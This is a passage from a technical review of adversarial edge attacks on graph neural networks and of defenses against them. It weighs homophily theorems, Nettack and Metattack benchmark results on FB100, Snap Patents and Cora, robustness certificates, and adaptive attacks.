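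By the second part of Theorem 1, changing the target's own edges raises the loss more than changing edges further away. A change two steps away doesn't affect the target's first-layer average, so only one of the two effects remains. This fits the experiments Zügner and colleagues ran when they introduced Nettack. Direct attacks did significant damage even when the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed more changes and a view of 75% of the graph.

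Zhu and colleagues point out that the converse of Theorem 1 is false. An edge can lower homophily without being an effective attack. In the example with ten neighbors and h = 0.8, adding an edge to a node of another class that also has ten neighbors raises the loss from −1 to about −0.87. An attacker would need at least eight such edges to change the prediction. On real graphs, cross-class edges can even help. In the experiment where Ma and colleagues arranged Cora's classes in a circle, adding thousands of cross-class edges ended up improving accuracy. That GCN was trained on the new edges, whereas the theorem assumes fixed weights.

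### Heterophilous graphs

If h is below 1/C, the partner's neighborhood contains fewer nodes of its own class than chance would give. The more neighbors the partner has, the less its own features count in its first-layer average, and eventually s(d_a) becomes negative. Theorem 2 gives the point at which T becomes negative too. Two conditions have to hold, and the target must also have more than C − 2 neighbors:

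$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2} \quad\text{and}\quad h < \frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}$$

The loss then increases only if the attacker adds a same-class edge or removes a cross-class edge, both of which raise homophily. If the target or the partner has too few neighbors, the harmful changes are the same as on a homophilous graph.

For five classes and a target with ten neighbors, the first condition is d_a ≥ 12 × 4 / 7 = 6.9, so the partner needs at least seven neighbors. If the partner has 20 neighbors, changes that raise homophily do harm only when h is below 92 / 1100, or about 0.084. If both nodes have 50 neighbors, the threshold is about 0.168. The threshold approaches 1/C = 0.2 as both nodes gain neighbors but never reaches it.

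The table shows the reversal for the same target when h = 0, meaning no edge joins nodes of the same class before the attack.

| Partner's neighbors | Effect of its own features | Effect of its neighborhood | T | New edge that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.47 | to another class |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 | to another class |
| 6 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.02 | to another class |
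| 7 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.003 | to the same class |
| 20 | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.10 | to the same class |
| 50 | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.13 | to the same class |

Neither theorem applies when h = (d − C + 1) / (dC), which is 0.12 in this example. The average over eleven nodes then contains 2.2 nodes of each class, so no weights can recover the target's class from it.

With only two classes, the reversal needs far fewer neighbors. In the marketplace from the previous section, sellers deal only with buyers, so C = 2 and h = 0. For a seller with five buyers, the first condition becomes d_a ≥ 7/5, so a partner with two neighbors is enough. This happens because a two-layer network also uses a node's second-step neighbors, the neighbors of its neighbors. A seller's second-step neighbors are normally sellers, but linking the target to another seller adds that seller's buyers to them.

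The averages show that the reversed attack is also the stronger one here. An edge to a seller with five buyers lowers the target's margin (its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one) by about 20%. An edge to a buyer with one other seller lowers it by about 5%, and an edge to a buyer with more sellers doesn't lower it at all. In such a graph, premise 1 is backwards, because the edges that most help the attacker join nodes of the same class.

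### Nettack with one edge per target

To check the theorems on real graphs, Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to change one edge per target. For each graph, they drew three sets of 60 random targets and counted only effective attacks on nodes that Nettack's substitute GCN had classified correctly beforehand.

| Graph | Attacks counted | Edge additions | Lower homophily, by true label | Lower homophily, by predicted label |
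|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

On the three citation networks, every attack lowered homophily, as Theorem 1 requires. On FB100 and Snap Patents, the result depends on whether homophily is measured with the GCN's predicted labels or the true labels. Every new edge joined two nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes, but half of the new edges on FB100 and 18 of the 51 on Snap Patents joined nodes with the same true label.

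The difference comes from misclassified partners. The theorems assume that the network classifies the partner correctly, and whenever it did, the partner's true class differed from the target's. A misclassified partner moves the GCN's scores for the target toward the class that the partner's features resemble, whatever its true class. For example, if the GCN misclassifies a patent from the first period as one from the third, linking it to a target from the first period moves the target's scores toward the third, even though both patents belong to the same class.

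Such partners are easy to find in these two graphs because the GCN classifies them poorly. Its accuracy without an attack is 54.2% on FB100 and 26.7% on Snap Patents, not far above chance. There is no obvious reason why the features should reveal the class in either graph. On FB100, the labels are students' reported genders, and the features describe their education and accommodation. On Snap Patents, the labels are the periods in which the patents were granted, and the features come from patent metadata.

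In the true-label column, about 35% of the edges Nettack added to Snap Patents join patents of the same class, compared with 13.4% of the graph's original edges. On average, then, the attacks *raised* the homophily ratio. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. On FB100, 50% of the new edges and 53% of the original ones join students of the same gender, so the ratio stayed about the same.

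Zhu and colleagues conclude that effective attacks tend to increase heterophily on both kinds of graph. This is true only if we define heterophily using the GCN's predicted labels. That definition is less useful to a defender, because the predictions of a model that is right a quarter of the time are a poor guide to which edges are genuine.

### Partners with one or two neighbors

The reversal in Theorem 2 didn't occur in the experiment. The same-class edges came from misclassified partners. Almost every partner on FB100 and Snap Patents had only one or two neighbors, and none had more than five, which is too few for T to be negative on either graph.

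Part of the explanation is that a GCN weights each neighbor by 1/√(d_i d_j), which is larger for neighbors with few neighbors of their own. Each degree counts the node itself and the new edge, so a target that had ten neighbors before the attack has a degree of 12. A new partner that had one neighbor gets a weight of 1/√(12 × 3) = 0.17, while one that had 50 gets 1/√(12 × 52) = 0.04.

Other work supports this. *GUARD* (2022), a paper on defending individual nodes, ran three other gradient-based attacks on Cora and Pubmed and examined the 500 nodes that the attacks used most often as partners. Most had two neighbors or fewer, and almost half had fewer than two. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that two newer attacks also usually chose partners with fewer neighbors than the average node in the graph. These partners belonged to a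 different class from the target, and the model was confident of their class.

*Structack* (2021) tested which added edges harm a GCN most, without using a gradient or substitute model to choose them. It sorted the nodes into ten equal groups by number of neighbors. For each pair of groups, it added edges between random nodes from the two groups until the graph had 5% more edges, then trained a GCN on the result. Edges between nodes with few neighbors did the most damage, and edges between nodes far apart in the graph did more damage than edges between nearby ones.

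This pattern depends on the model under attack, though. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, adaptive attacks on whole graphs also tended to use nodes with few neighbors, but attacks on SVD-GCN connected nodes with very many neighbors. SVD-GCN is a defense that replaces the graph with an approximation built from its most important eigenvectors, in which nodes with many neighbors dominate. An attack adapted to such a defense on a heterophilous graph could therefore add edges to the nodes for which Theorem 2 gives the reverse result. Zhu and colleagues test the accuracy of a defense of this type, but they attack it with edges that Nettack computed on a GCN.

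### Limits of the theorems

The proof leaves out the new edge's effect on the partner, which matters when the partner has few neighbors. Because an edge works in both directions, the target also enters the partner's average, and in the second layer some of the target's own features come back to it. If the partner already had two neighbors, the target makes up a quarter of the partner's new average. Zhu and colleagues assume that the new edge changes only the target's average and that the number of values in each average stays the same.

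Without these two assumptions, the thresholds can change. In the example with five classes, h = 0 and a target with ten neighbors, a same-class edge harms the target only if the partner has at least 13 neighbors, rather than at least 7. A cross-class edge to a partner with two neighbors slightly helps the target, although the table above predicts harm. In the two-class marketplace, the threshold remains at two neighbors. The direction of the harmful change does depend on the number of neighbors, as Theorem 2 states, but the theorem's inequalities are too rough to determine which edges are harmful in a particular graph.

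The theorems also cover only one edge. Real attackers have larger budgets and can combine harmful edges with harmless ones. If an attacker adds k cross-class edges to a graph with m edges, h falls to hm / (m + k). For Cora and a 20% budget, h drops from 0.80 to 0.67, which the graph's owner might notice. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) proposes an attack loss that keeps the drop below a chosen limit. This is compatible with Theorem 1 because the attacker can make up for harmful cross-class edges by adding same-class edges elsewhere, though this uses part of the budget.

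The theorems also assume that a node's cross-class neighbors come equally from all other classes. This assumption fails for the heterophilous graphs whose edges are most useful, such as the circular version of Cora, where each class has its own pattern of neighbors. The theorems treat all cross-class edges alike. On such a graph, one cross-class edge may fit the pattern and another may break it, but h changes by the same amount in both cases.

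The theory applies even less directly to poisoning, because the model then trains on the attacked graph and its weights change. The experiment with one edge per target doesn't test whether the theory still holds in that case, since Nettack searches for its edges with the substitute's weights fixed. On FB100 and Snap Patents, the substitute also classified so poorly that a better model might be vulnerable to different edges.

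Even where the theory applies, neither heterophilous test graph was likely to show the reversal. FB100 was unlikely to show it because Theorem 1 covers that graph. On Snap Patents, with five classes and an h of 0.134, the inequalities require a target with at least 12 neighbors and, for a target with exactly 12, a partner with almost 200. The average patent in the sample has about five neighbors. The test includes no strongly heterophilous graph with few classes, where premise 1 should fail most clearly.

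### Finding attack edges among dissimilar neighbors

For homophilous graphs, the theorem and the experiment both support premise 1. The support for heterophilous graphs is weaker and concerns predicted classes, while a similarity-based defense compares features. The two are nearly the same in the theorems, where features are noisy labels, but they can differ on real graphs. *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu 2024, a different Zhu) reports that attackers tend to join two nodes whose neighbors have dissimilar features, and that this describes the attacks better than dissimilarity between the two nodes' own features.

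Even if every attack edge joined dissimilar nodes, a defense could still fail on a heterophilous graph, because most genuine edges there do too. Suppose an attacker adds one edge to a node with five genuine neighbors, and a defense given the true labels deletes every cross-class edge. On Cora, about one of the five neighbors belongs to another class, so the defense would delete that edge along with the attack edge and keep the other four. On Snap Patents, more than four of the five belong to another class on average, so the defense would delete nearly all of the node's genuine edges. If the attack edge instead joined two patents of the same class, like 35% of those in Nettack's sample, it would remain and could be the node's only edge.

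Real defenses don't have the labels, but something similar happens when they compare node features. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that GNNGuard prunes nearly all the edges of heterophilous graphs. Even if Premise 1 holds, attack edges are easy to find only if genuine edges look different from them, and on these graphs most don't.

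## FB100 and Snap Patents: defenses under attack and models that keep a node apart from its neighbors

Zhu and colleagues also used FB100 and Snap Patents to test how accurate defended models remain when a graph with little homophily is attacked. Some models in their benchmark keep a node's own features separate from those of its neighbors. Researchers first used this design to improve accuracy on heterophilous graphs that were not under attack, and the 2022 paper argues that it also protects against false edges.

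### The benchmark

For each graph, Zhu and colleagues drew three sets of 60 target nodes for Nettack. The attack could change one edge for each of a target's neighbors, so a typical FB100 target, with about 78 neighbors, ended up with roughly as many false edges as genuine ones. In separate runs, Metattack had a budget of edge changes equal to 20% of the graph's edges.

Zügner and colleagues attacked only nodes that a GCN had classified correctly before the attack. Zhu and colleagues picked targets at random, because the older method favors the GCN on graphs where other models are more accurate. The three sets total 180 targets per graph, so each target accounts for 0.56 percentage points.

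The benchmark compares four groups of models:

- undefended models: a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor, and the features-only MLP
- models with a defense: GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, GCN-SVD and GCN-SMGDC
- models that keep a node's own features apart
- models that combine this design with the defense in GCN-SVD or GCN-SMGDC

GCN-SVD, called SVD-GCN in the previous section, uses a low-rank approximation of the graph. GCN-SMGDC replaces the neighborhood average with a robust average that gives outlying neighbors little weight. Unlike GNNGuard, neither compares node features directly. The benchmark doesn't include GCN-Jaccard.

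### Accuracy under attack

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after poisoning. The Nettack columns cover the targets and the Metattack columns cover the whole test set.

| Model | FB100, Nettack | Snap Patents, Nettack | FB100, Metattack | Snap Patents, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.1 → 0.0 | 30.6 → 2.2 | 54.2 → 52.6 | 26.7 → 24.4 |
| GAT | 60.6 → 0.6 | 30.6 → 3.9 | 61.7 → 50.4 | 27.3 → 25.0 |
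| GNNGuard | 67.2 → 0.6 | 28.3 → 9.4 | 65.7 → 60.9 | 26.5 → 23.8 |
| Pro-GNN | 51.1 → 33.9 | 27.2 → 17.8 | 49.8 → 53.4 | 27.5 → 24.8 |
| GCN-SVD | 50.6 → 41.7 | 27.8 → 25.0 | 55.5 → 55.0 | 26.6 → 25.3 |
| GCN-SMGDC | 51.1 → 16.7 | 28.3 → 20.6 | 52.0 → 50.8 | 26.1 → 24.7 |
| MLP | 57.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 26.3 |

Under Nettack, the MLP, which ignores edges, did far better on both graphs than GNNGuard, which filters them. On FB100, GNNGuard classified 121 of the 180 targets correctly before the attack and one afterwards. The MLP got 104 right, and random guessing would get about 90. On Snap Patents, GNNGuard went from 51 correct targets to 17, compared with 54 for the MLP.

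If GNNGuard had pruned every edge around a target, it would have scored about as well as the MLP. It scored close to zero on FB100, so it must have kept many of the attack edges and given them enough weight to decide the prediction. This is probably because the features describe education and accommodation, while the label is gender. Two students of different genders can live in the same building and study the same subject, and a filter that compares these features would keep an edge between them. This is only an inference, since Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the similarity of the nodes joined by attack edges. They also ran Zhang and Zitnik's original code and got the same 0.6%, so the failure isn't specific to their implementation.

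Pro-GNN did better, but its results are little evidence about the effect of using similarity, because the settings listed in the paper's appendix give the feature-smoothness term a weight (`lambda_` in the code) of 0. Without this term, Pro-GNN no longer penalizes edges between dissimilar nodes and only encourages a sparse, low-rank graph that stays close to the original. GCN-SVD, which also relies on low rank, was the best of the four defenses under Nettack. All four still scored below the MLP on both graphs.

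### Where GNNGuard does well

GNNGuard does much better on the unattacked FB100 graph, where it reached 65.7%, the highest accuracy of any model in the benchmark. It beat the GCN by 11 points and the MLP by 9, so the edges help predict gender, although only 53% of them join students of the same gender. The homophily ratio is an average over all edges, and GNNGuard doesn't treat them all alike. Friends with similar accommodation and education may share a gender more often than other friends do, for instance if some student halls are single-sex. The paper doesn't report the homophily ratio of the edges that GNNGuard kept, which would show whether this is the case.

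Under Metattack, GNNGuard kept 60.9% accuracy on FB100, 4 points more than the MLP. This probably differs from its result under Nettack because the two attacks place false edges differently. Metattack's budget on FB100 is about 15,700 edges, or about 15 per node if it spreads them evenly, compared with 78 genuine ones. Nettack chooses edges for each target and adds about as many as the target already has. Metattack was also weak on this graph, where even the undefended GCN lost less than 2 points. This may be because a GCN that is right 54% of the time is a poor guide to which edges would do damage.

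On Snap Patents, GNNGuard's clean accuracy was about the same as the GCN's, and under Metattack it fell below the MLP.

### Whether these graphs test heterophily

FB100 is only weakly heterophilous, so its results show how a defense behaves when edges are almost unrelated to class on average, not when every edge joins different classes, as in the marketplace of buyers and sellers.

Snap Patents is heterophilous, but no model in the benchmark classifies its nodes well. Clean accuracy on the full test set was between 26% and 28% for every model, and the best GNN beat the MLP by only 1.4 percentage points.

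This limits what the results show about the third premise, that deleting genuine edges by mistake does little harm. On both graphs, GNNGuard's clean accuracy was higher than the GCN's or about equal to it, so the premise appears to hold. But a plain GCN gains little from the edges of these two graphs. The circular version of Cora, whose cross-class edges help a GCN, would have been a much harder test for a filter.

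### Keeping a node's own features separate

In a GCN, a node counts as one of its own neighbors. With 78 neighbors, its own features make up about 1/79 of the average, and after an attack that doubles the number of neighbors they make up about 1/157. The alternative is to process the two kinds of information separately and combine them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues write one layer of such a model as

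$$r_v^{(k)} = \text{ENC}\Big(\text{AGGR}_1\big(r_v^{(k-1)},\dots,r_v^{(0)}\big),\ \text{AGGR}_2\big(\{r_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here r_v is the vector representing node v after a given layer, and N(v) is the set of v's neighbors, excluding v itself. AGGR₁ collects the node's own vectors from earlier layers, AGGR₂ combines the neighbors' vectors, and ENC merges the two results. The initial vector r_v⁽⁰⁾ comes from v's features alone, so no edge attack can change it.

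The machine-learning paper from the first section, for example, has a value of 0.6 and cites papers with values of 0.8 and 1.0. Two false edges to biology papers with value 0 lowered the GCN's average to 0.48, below the cutoff of 0.5. If a model instead gives half the weight to the paper's own value and half to the average of its neighbors, the result after the attack is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525, and the paper stays in the right class. A third false edge would lower the result to 0.48. If the paper's own value had nine tenths of the weight, no number of these edges could lower the result below 0.54.

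Zhu and colleagues tested six existing models that fit this formula.

| Model | The node's own part | The neighbors' part | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | its vector from the previous layer | mean of the neighbors' vectors | side by side |
| H₂GCN | first vector, carried to the last layer | separate averages one and two steps away | side by side |
| GPR-GNN | first vector times a learned weight | one learned weight for each number of steps | sum |
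| FAGCN | first vector times a fixed weight | weighted sum over neighbors | sum |
| CPGNN | class scores predicted from its features | neighbors' scores times a compatibility matrix | sum |
| APPNP | class scores predicted from its features | average of the neighbors' scores | sum with fixed weights |

"Side by side" means that the two parts occupy different columns of a longer vector, so the model can apply different weights to each in the next step.

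CPGNN is the model that addresses heterophily most directly. It computes

$$R^{(k)} = R^{(0)} + A\,R^{(k-1)}\,\bar{H}$$

where R⁽⁰⁾ holds the class scores that come from each node's own features and A is the adjacency matrix. The matrix H̄ holds learned values for how strongly each class tends to connect to each other class. In the marketplace, H̄ would turn a neighbor's high score for "buyer" into evidence that the node itself is a seller.

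APPNP has a similar structure without the compatibility matrix:

$$R^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{A}_{\text{sym}}\,R^{(k-1)} + \alpha R^{(0)}$$

Ã_sym is the GCN's normalized adjacency matrix. Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.9, which leaves about a tenth of the weight for the neighbors, so their APPNP is close to an MLP. On clean Cora it scored 72.9%, roughly midway between the MLP's 64.6% and the GCN's 83.1%.

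### Theorem 3

The paper's theoretical argument for the design uses the simplified network from Theorems 1 and 2, in which features are noisy labels and every node has the same mix of neighbors. One layer is

$$f(A,X;\alpha) = \big((1-\alpha)\bar{A} + \alpha I\big)XW$$

where Ā averages over the neighbors and α is the weight of the node's own features. A layer that counts the node as one more neighbor is the case α = 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of neighbors. According to Theorem 3, if h is greater than 1/C and α is above 1/(d + 1), a single harmful edge change raises the attack loss by less than it would in the ordinary layer. (The paper writes the partner's number of neighbors instead of d, although the average in question is the target's. The theorem also mentions a two-layer network, but the proof calculates the loss for a single layer.)

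The proof includes an expression for the damage. For one added cross-class edge it simplifies to

$$\Delta L = \frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d\,\big[hC-1+\alpha C(1-h)\big]}$$

A larger α makes the numerator smaller because the new neighbor counts for less. It also makes the denominator larger because the node's own features get more weight, which makes its class stand out more. The loss starts at −1, so an increase of more than 1 causes a misclassification. The table shows the increase from one harmful edge when there are five classes and the target has ten neighbors.

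| α | h = 0.8 | h = 0 | Harmful edge when h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.40 | to the same class |
| 1/11 (ordinary layer) | 0.12 | 0.67 | to the same class |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.36 | to the same class |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | to another class |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | to another class |
| 1 (no edges) | 0 | 0 | none |

At h = 0.8, every increase in α makes the model less vulnerable, but at h = 0 a small increase makes it more vulnerable and a large one makes it less vulnerable. When h = 0 and α is low, the network identifies a class by its absence from the neighborhood, and the node's own features partly cancel that signal. At α = 0.2 they cancel it completely, and the network can't distinguish the classes. This is why the theorem requires h > 1/C.

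FB100 meets the theorem's condition. When homophily h is below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, the proof shows that giving slightly more weight to a node's own features helps only if the node has fewer than (C − 1)/(1 − hC) neighbors. This limit is about 12 for Snap Patents, and the average patent in the sample has about five neighbors, so the design should help most of its nodes as well.

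A bigger limitation is that the features in this network reveal the class perfectly. The noise is the same for every node of a class, so a model that ignores edges makes no mistakes, and the best α is always 1. The theorem shows that edge attacks do less damage to a model that relies less on edges, as one would expect. It does not cover how much accuracy the model loses by relying less on them, which depends on how informative the real features and edges are.

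### Results for separate aggregation

The table gives the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly after Nettack poisoned the graph.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.3 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GPR-GNN | 21.7 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| FAGCN | 26.1 | 25.6 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| H₂GCN | 38.9 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 16.7 |
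| CPGNN | 47.2 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 21.7 |
| APPNP | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| GCN-SVD | 53.3 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| H₂GCN-SVD | 70.0 | 65.0 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 71.7 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 26.7 |
| MLP | 64.4 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

All six models with the design did better than the GCN on all four graphs. The paper highlights gains over the best undefended model of up to 40 points on homophilous graphs (APPNP on Cora) and up to 48.9 on heterophilous ones (CPGNN on FB100). But the MLP beat APPNP on Cora by 6 points and CPGNN on FB100 by 8. None of the six models beat the MLP under Nettack on any of these graphs or on Pubmed, so the design alone gave no advantage over ignoring the edges under this attack.

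GPR-GNN and FAGCN hardly improved on the GCN on FB100, although both fit the formula. The formula requires a model to treat a node's own features separately but doesn't require it to give them much weight. GPR-GNN learns its weights from the training labels, so neighbors that help on the training data can end up with most of the influence. On the whole FB100 test set, GPR-GNN's clean accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 56.6% for the MLP, so it was getting a lot from the edges. GNNGuard and GAT also beat the MLP there by at least 5 points, and both fell to 0.6% under Nettack. CPGNN is the exception. It beat the MLP by almost 4 points on the clean graph and kept 49.4% accuracy under Nettack, though its clean accuracy varied a lot between runs.

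The design looks better under Metattack. On Cora, CPGNN scored 74.6% and the MLP 64.6%; on FB100, they scored 61.6% and 56.6%. But GNNGuard was within a point of CPGNN on both graphs. GPR-GNN did badly again on Citeseer, scoring 35.3%, 14 points below the undefended GCN.

### Adding a low-rank approximation

The best results under Nettack came from combining separate aggregation with GCN-SVD's preprocessing step, which approximates the adjacency matrix using only its strongest components, such as the 5 or 50 largest. A few false edges around a node with few neighbors barely affect these components, so the approximation mostly leaves those edges out. The step doesn't compare features, so it doesn't need edges to join similar nodes. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) makes the same point about GARNET, a later defense that builds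 a new reduced-rank graph, but criticizes the strong statistical assumption behind GARNET's graph construction.

On FB100, GraphSAGE-SVD kept 60.0% accuracy under Nettack, compared with 41.7% for GCN-SVD, the best existing defense. This 18.3-point gain is the paper's headline result. The gain over the MLP is only 2.2 points, or four targets out of 180, which is within the variation between runs. The two combined models beat the MLP by 6 to 7 points on Cora but were below it on Citeseer and Snap Patents. On Pubmed, H₂GCN-SVD tied with the MLP at 86.1%. Results were similar for attacks made after training. Combining the design with the robust average in GCN-SMGDC raised accuracy on FB100 from 16.7% to 47.2%, still 10 points below the MLP.

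Part of the gain over GCN-SVD depends on which version of GCN-SVD is the baseline. Its original description doesn't specify whether the 1s that make each node its own neighbor are added to the adjacency matrix before or after the low-rank approximation. Adding them afterwards, as the DeepRobust library does, gives a node's own features much more weight. On Citeseer with five components, the diagonal entries were on average 22 times as large as the others when the 1s were added afterwards, and 9 times as large when they were added first.

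Zhu and colleagues used the version with less weight on a node's own features, to isolate the effect of their design. The other version, from DeepRobust, was much more robust on homophilous graphs. With five components it kept 60.0% on Citeseer, against the 28.9% in the table, and with ten it kept 67.8% on Cora. On Snap Patents it reached 31.7%, more than either combined model. On FB100 neither version did better than 41.7%, so the gain there doesn't depend on this choice. The comparison supports the paper's main idea, since more weight on a node's own features made the same defense more robust. But an owner who already uses the DeepRobust version would gain less from switching than the headline figure suggests.

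### Certificates

A model that withstands Nettack may fail against another attack, so Zhu and colleagues also computed robustness certificates, which guarantee that changing up to a certain number of edges can't alter a prediction. They used randomized smoothing, which creates many randomly altered copies of the graph, has the model classify a node in each copy, and takes the most common answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a few edge changes to the original graph can't change the result. In the main setting, each missing edge had a 0.1% chance of being added and each existing edge had a 40% chance of being removed. The certificates hold with 99% confidence and apply to the voting version of the model, not to the model itself.

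The table reports accumulated certifications. For each combination of numbers of added and deleted edges, this measure takes the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering that many changes, then adds up the shares. The last column repeats the accuracy under Nettack for comparison.

| Model | Cora | FB100 | Snap Patents | FB100 accuracy under Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
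| GCN | 1.40 | 5.19 | 0.32 | 0.0% |
| GPR-GNN | 4.42 | 5.81 | 0.52 | 2.8% |
| FAGCN | 4.30 | 7.45 | 1.41 | 6.1% |
| CPGNN | 1.87 | 6.80 | 1.45 | 49.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 33.9% |
| H₂GCN | 3.96 | 8.12 | 1.44 | 27.8% |
| APPNP | 10.11 | 8.90 | 3.54 | 36.7% |

All the models with separate aggregation did better than the GCN and GAT here, and APPNP scored 11 times as high as the GCN on Snap Patents. APPNP leads because, with α = 0.9, it is the model in the comparison most like an MLP, whose predictions don't depend on edges and are therefore certified against any number of edge changes. The smoothing also favors such models on Snap Patents, because it adds about five random edges to the average node and leaves about three genuine ones.

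The certificates are a poor guide to performance under the attacks in the benchmark. FAGCN had a better certificate score than CPGNN on FB100 but did far worse against Nettack. Most certificates cover very few added edges. On Cora and Citeseer, the average was less than one edge for every model except APPNP, while Nettack often adds dozens of edges to a node on FB100. Zhu and colleagues accept that certificates can't replace tests with real attacks. They also left out GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and all the low-rank models, because these would have to process every random copy from scratch, so the models that performed best under Nettack have no certificates.

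### Attacks designed for the defense

Zhu and colleagues transferred all of their attacks from a GCN, which favors models that work differently. An adaptive attack could do more damage.

This objection affects some results more than others. GNNGuard's 0.6% accuracy on FB100 would still show that it is vulnerable, however the attacker found the attack. But GraphSAGE-SVD's 60.0% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack.

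*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, examines how much difference this makes for defenses in general. They sorted 49 published defenses into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven, mostly by citation count. The seven include GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, SVD-GCN (their name for GCN-SVD) and a defense related to the robust average in GCN-SMGDC. They designed attacks on each one using full knowledge of the model and its defense. They tuned both the defenses and the plain GCN baseline to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

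The main measure compares each defense with an MLP that uses only node features. It is the area between the defense's accuracy, plotted against the number of changed edges, and the MLP's accuracy, up to the point where the defense drops below the MLP. A score of 0% means no better than the MLP, and 100% means perfect accuracy. This score and a similar one for attacks on single nodes fell by 40% on average when adaptive attacks replaced transferred ones. Under attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it.

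SVD-GCN suffered most. The edges Nettack usually adds fail against it because the low-rank approximation removes them. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible edge fits the strongest components and steered the attack toward edges that would survive. On Cora-ML, changes equal to 2% of the edges pushed its accuracy below 24%. The researchers took about three days to develop the first working version of this attack and about half an hour to develop the one on GCN-Jaccard.

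This is a serious problem for the best results in the 2022 benchmark, because H₂GCN-SVD and GraphSAGE-SVD use the same low-rank step. Both models keep a node's own features separate from its neighbors', and that separation doesn't depend on which edges an attacker chooses, so they might not collapse as completely as SVD-GCN did. But an attacker could still corrupt the information a node receives from its neighbors, and nothing in the design prevents accuracy from falling below the MLP's, so the 2-point lead on FB100 could easily disappear.

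Against GNNGuard, the adaptive attacks deleted edges unusually often. A filter can remove edges that an attacker adds, but it can't restore edges that an attacker deletes. Zhu and colleagues' one-edge experiments consisted almost entirely of additions, so they don't show how much damage deletions would do on FB100 or Snap Patents.

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, which are both homophilous, and none of the seven defenses they tested was designed for heterophily. Results differed between the two graphs, and they asked whether robustness might be even worse on others.

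### Later tests of models for heterophilous graphs

Research since 2022 only partly fills this gap. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) trains models on graphs that an attacker keeps changing, so that they learn to handle false edges. With this training, GPR-GNN gained 10 to 30 points under two gradient-based attacks, LR-BCD and PR-BCD, while the GCN gained 4 to 8. GPR-GNN's collapse on FB100 may therefore be due more to ordinary training than to its architecture. The weights that let it rely heavily on a node's neighbors can also shift away from them when attacks during training make the neighbors unreliable.

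*Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks* (2023) tested three attacks on GPNN, a model built for heterophilous graphs, using the Squirrel network of Wikipedia pages. One attack poisoned the graph before training. The other two were adapted from attacks made after training, and one of these added more cross-class edges. All three greatly reduced accuracy. A model can thus handle a graph whose edges mostly join different classes and still fail when an attacker adds more such edges, because the added edges needn't follow the pattern it learned.

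A direct test would optimize an attack against H₂GCN or CPGNN on a clearly heterophilous graph whose edges help classification, and compare the result with an MLP. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) comes close. It attacks a model on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small heterophilous networks of university web pages, with changes calculated from the graph and the model's learned weights. However, the model is a plain two-layer GCN, and the attack changes node features, which would also harm an MLP. The paper leaves H₂GCN, GPR-GNN and LINKX, another model for heterophilous graphs, to future work.

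## Chameleon and Squirrel: a zero error rate from a graph without edges

On FB100, GNNGuard must have kept many of the false edges, and it classified fewer than 1% of the attacked nodes correctly. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles, it deletes every edge, so no attack changes its predictions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore reports an error rate under attack of 0.00%. This means only that the attacks had no effect, and the model may still classify the articles poorly.

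Chameleon and the larger Squirrel are the benchmark's two heterophilous graphs. In each, the nodes are English Wikipedia articles on one topic, the edges are mutual links, and the features record which informative nouns occur in the text. The five classes are levels of monthly traffic. Linked articles often have very different traffic.

### The setup

The benchmark took 453,461 training runs. About 354,500 of these were for choosing settings, because Ngo and colleagues tuned every model on unattacked data before attacking it. They argue that earlier studies often attacked models with fixed settings that nobody would use in practice. Without tuning, the measured success of an attack changed by about 5 points on average and by up to 19.

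They compared six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on four undefended models and nine defended ones. They used Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel, and ran a few tests on ogbn-arxiv, which was too large for most of the attacks.

For each graph, they drew five random splits with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and trained each tuned model three times per split. They then picked 50 test nodes that the model had classified correctly:

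- 10 with the most neighbors
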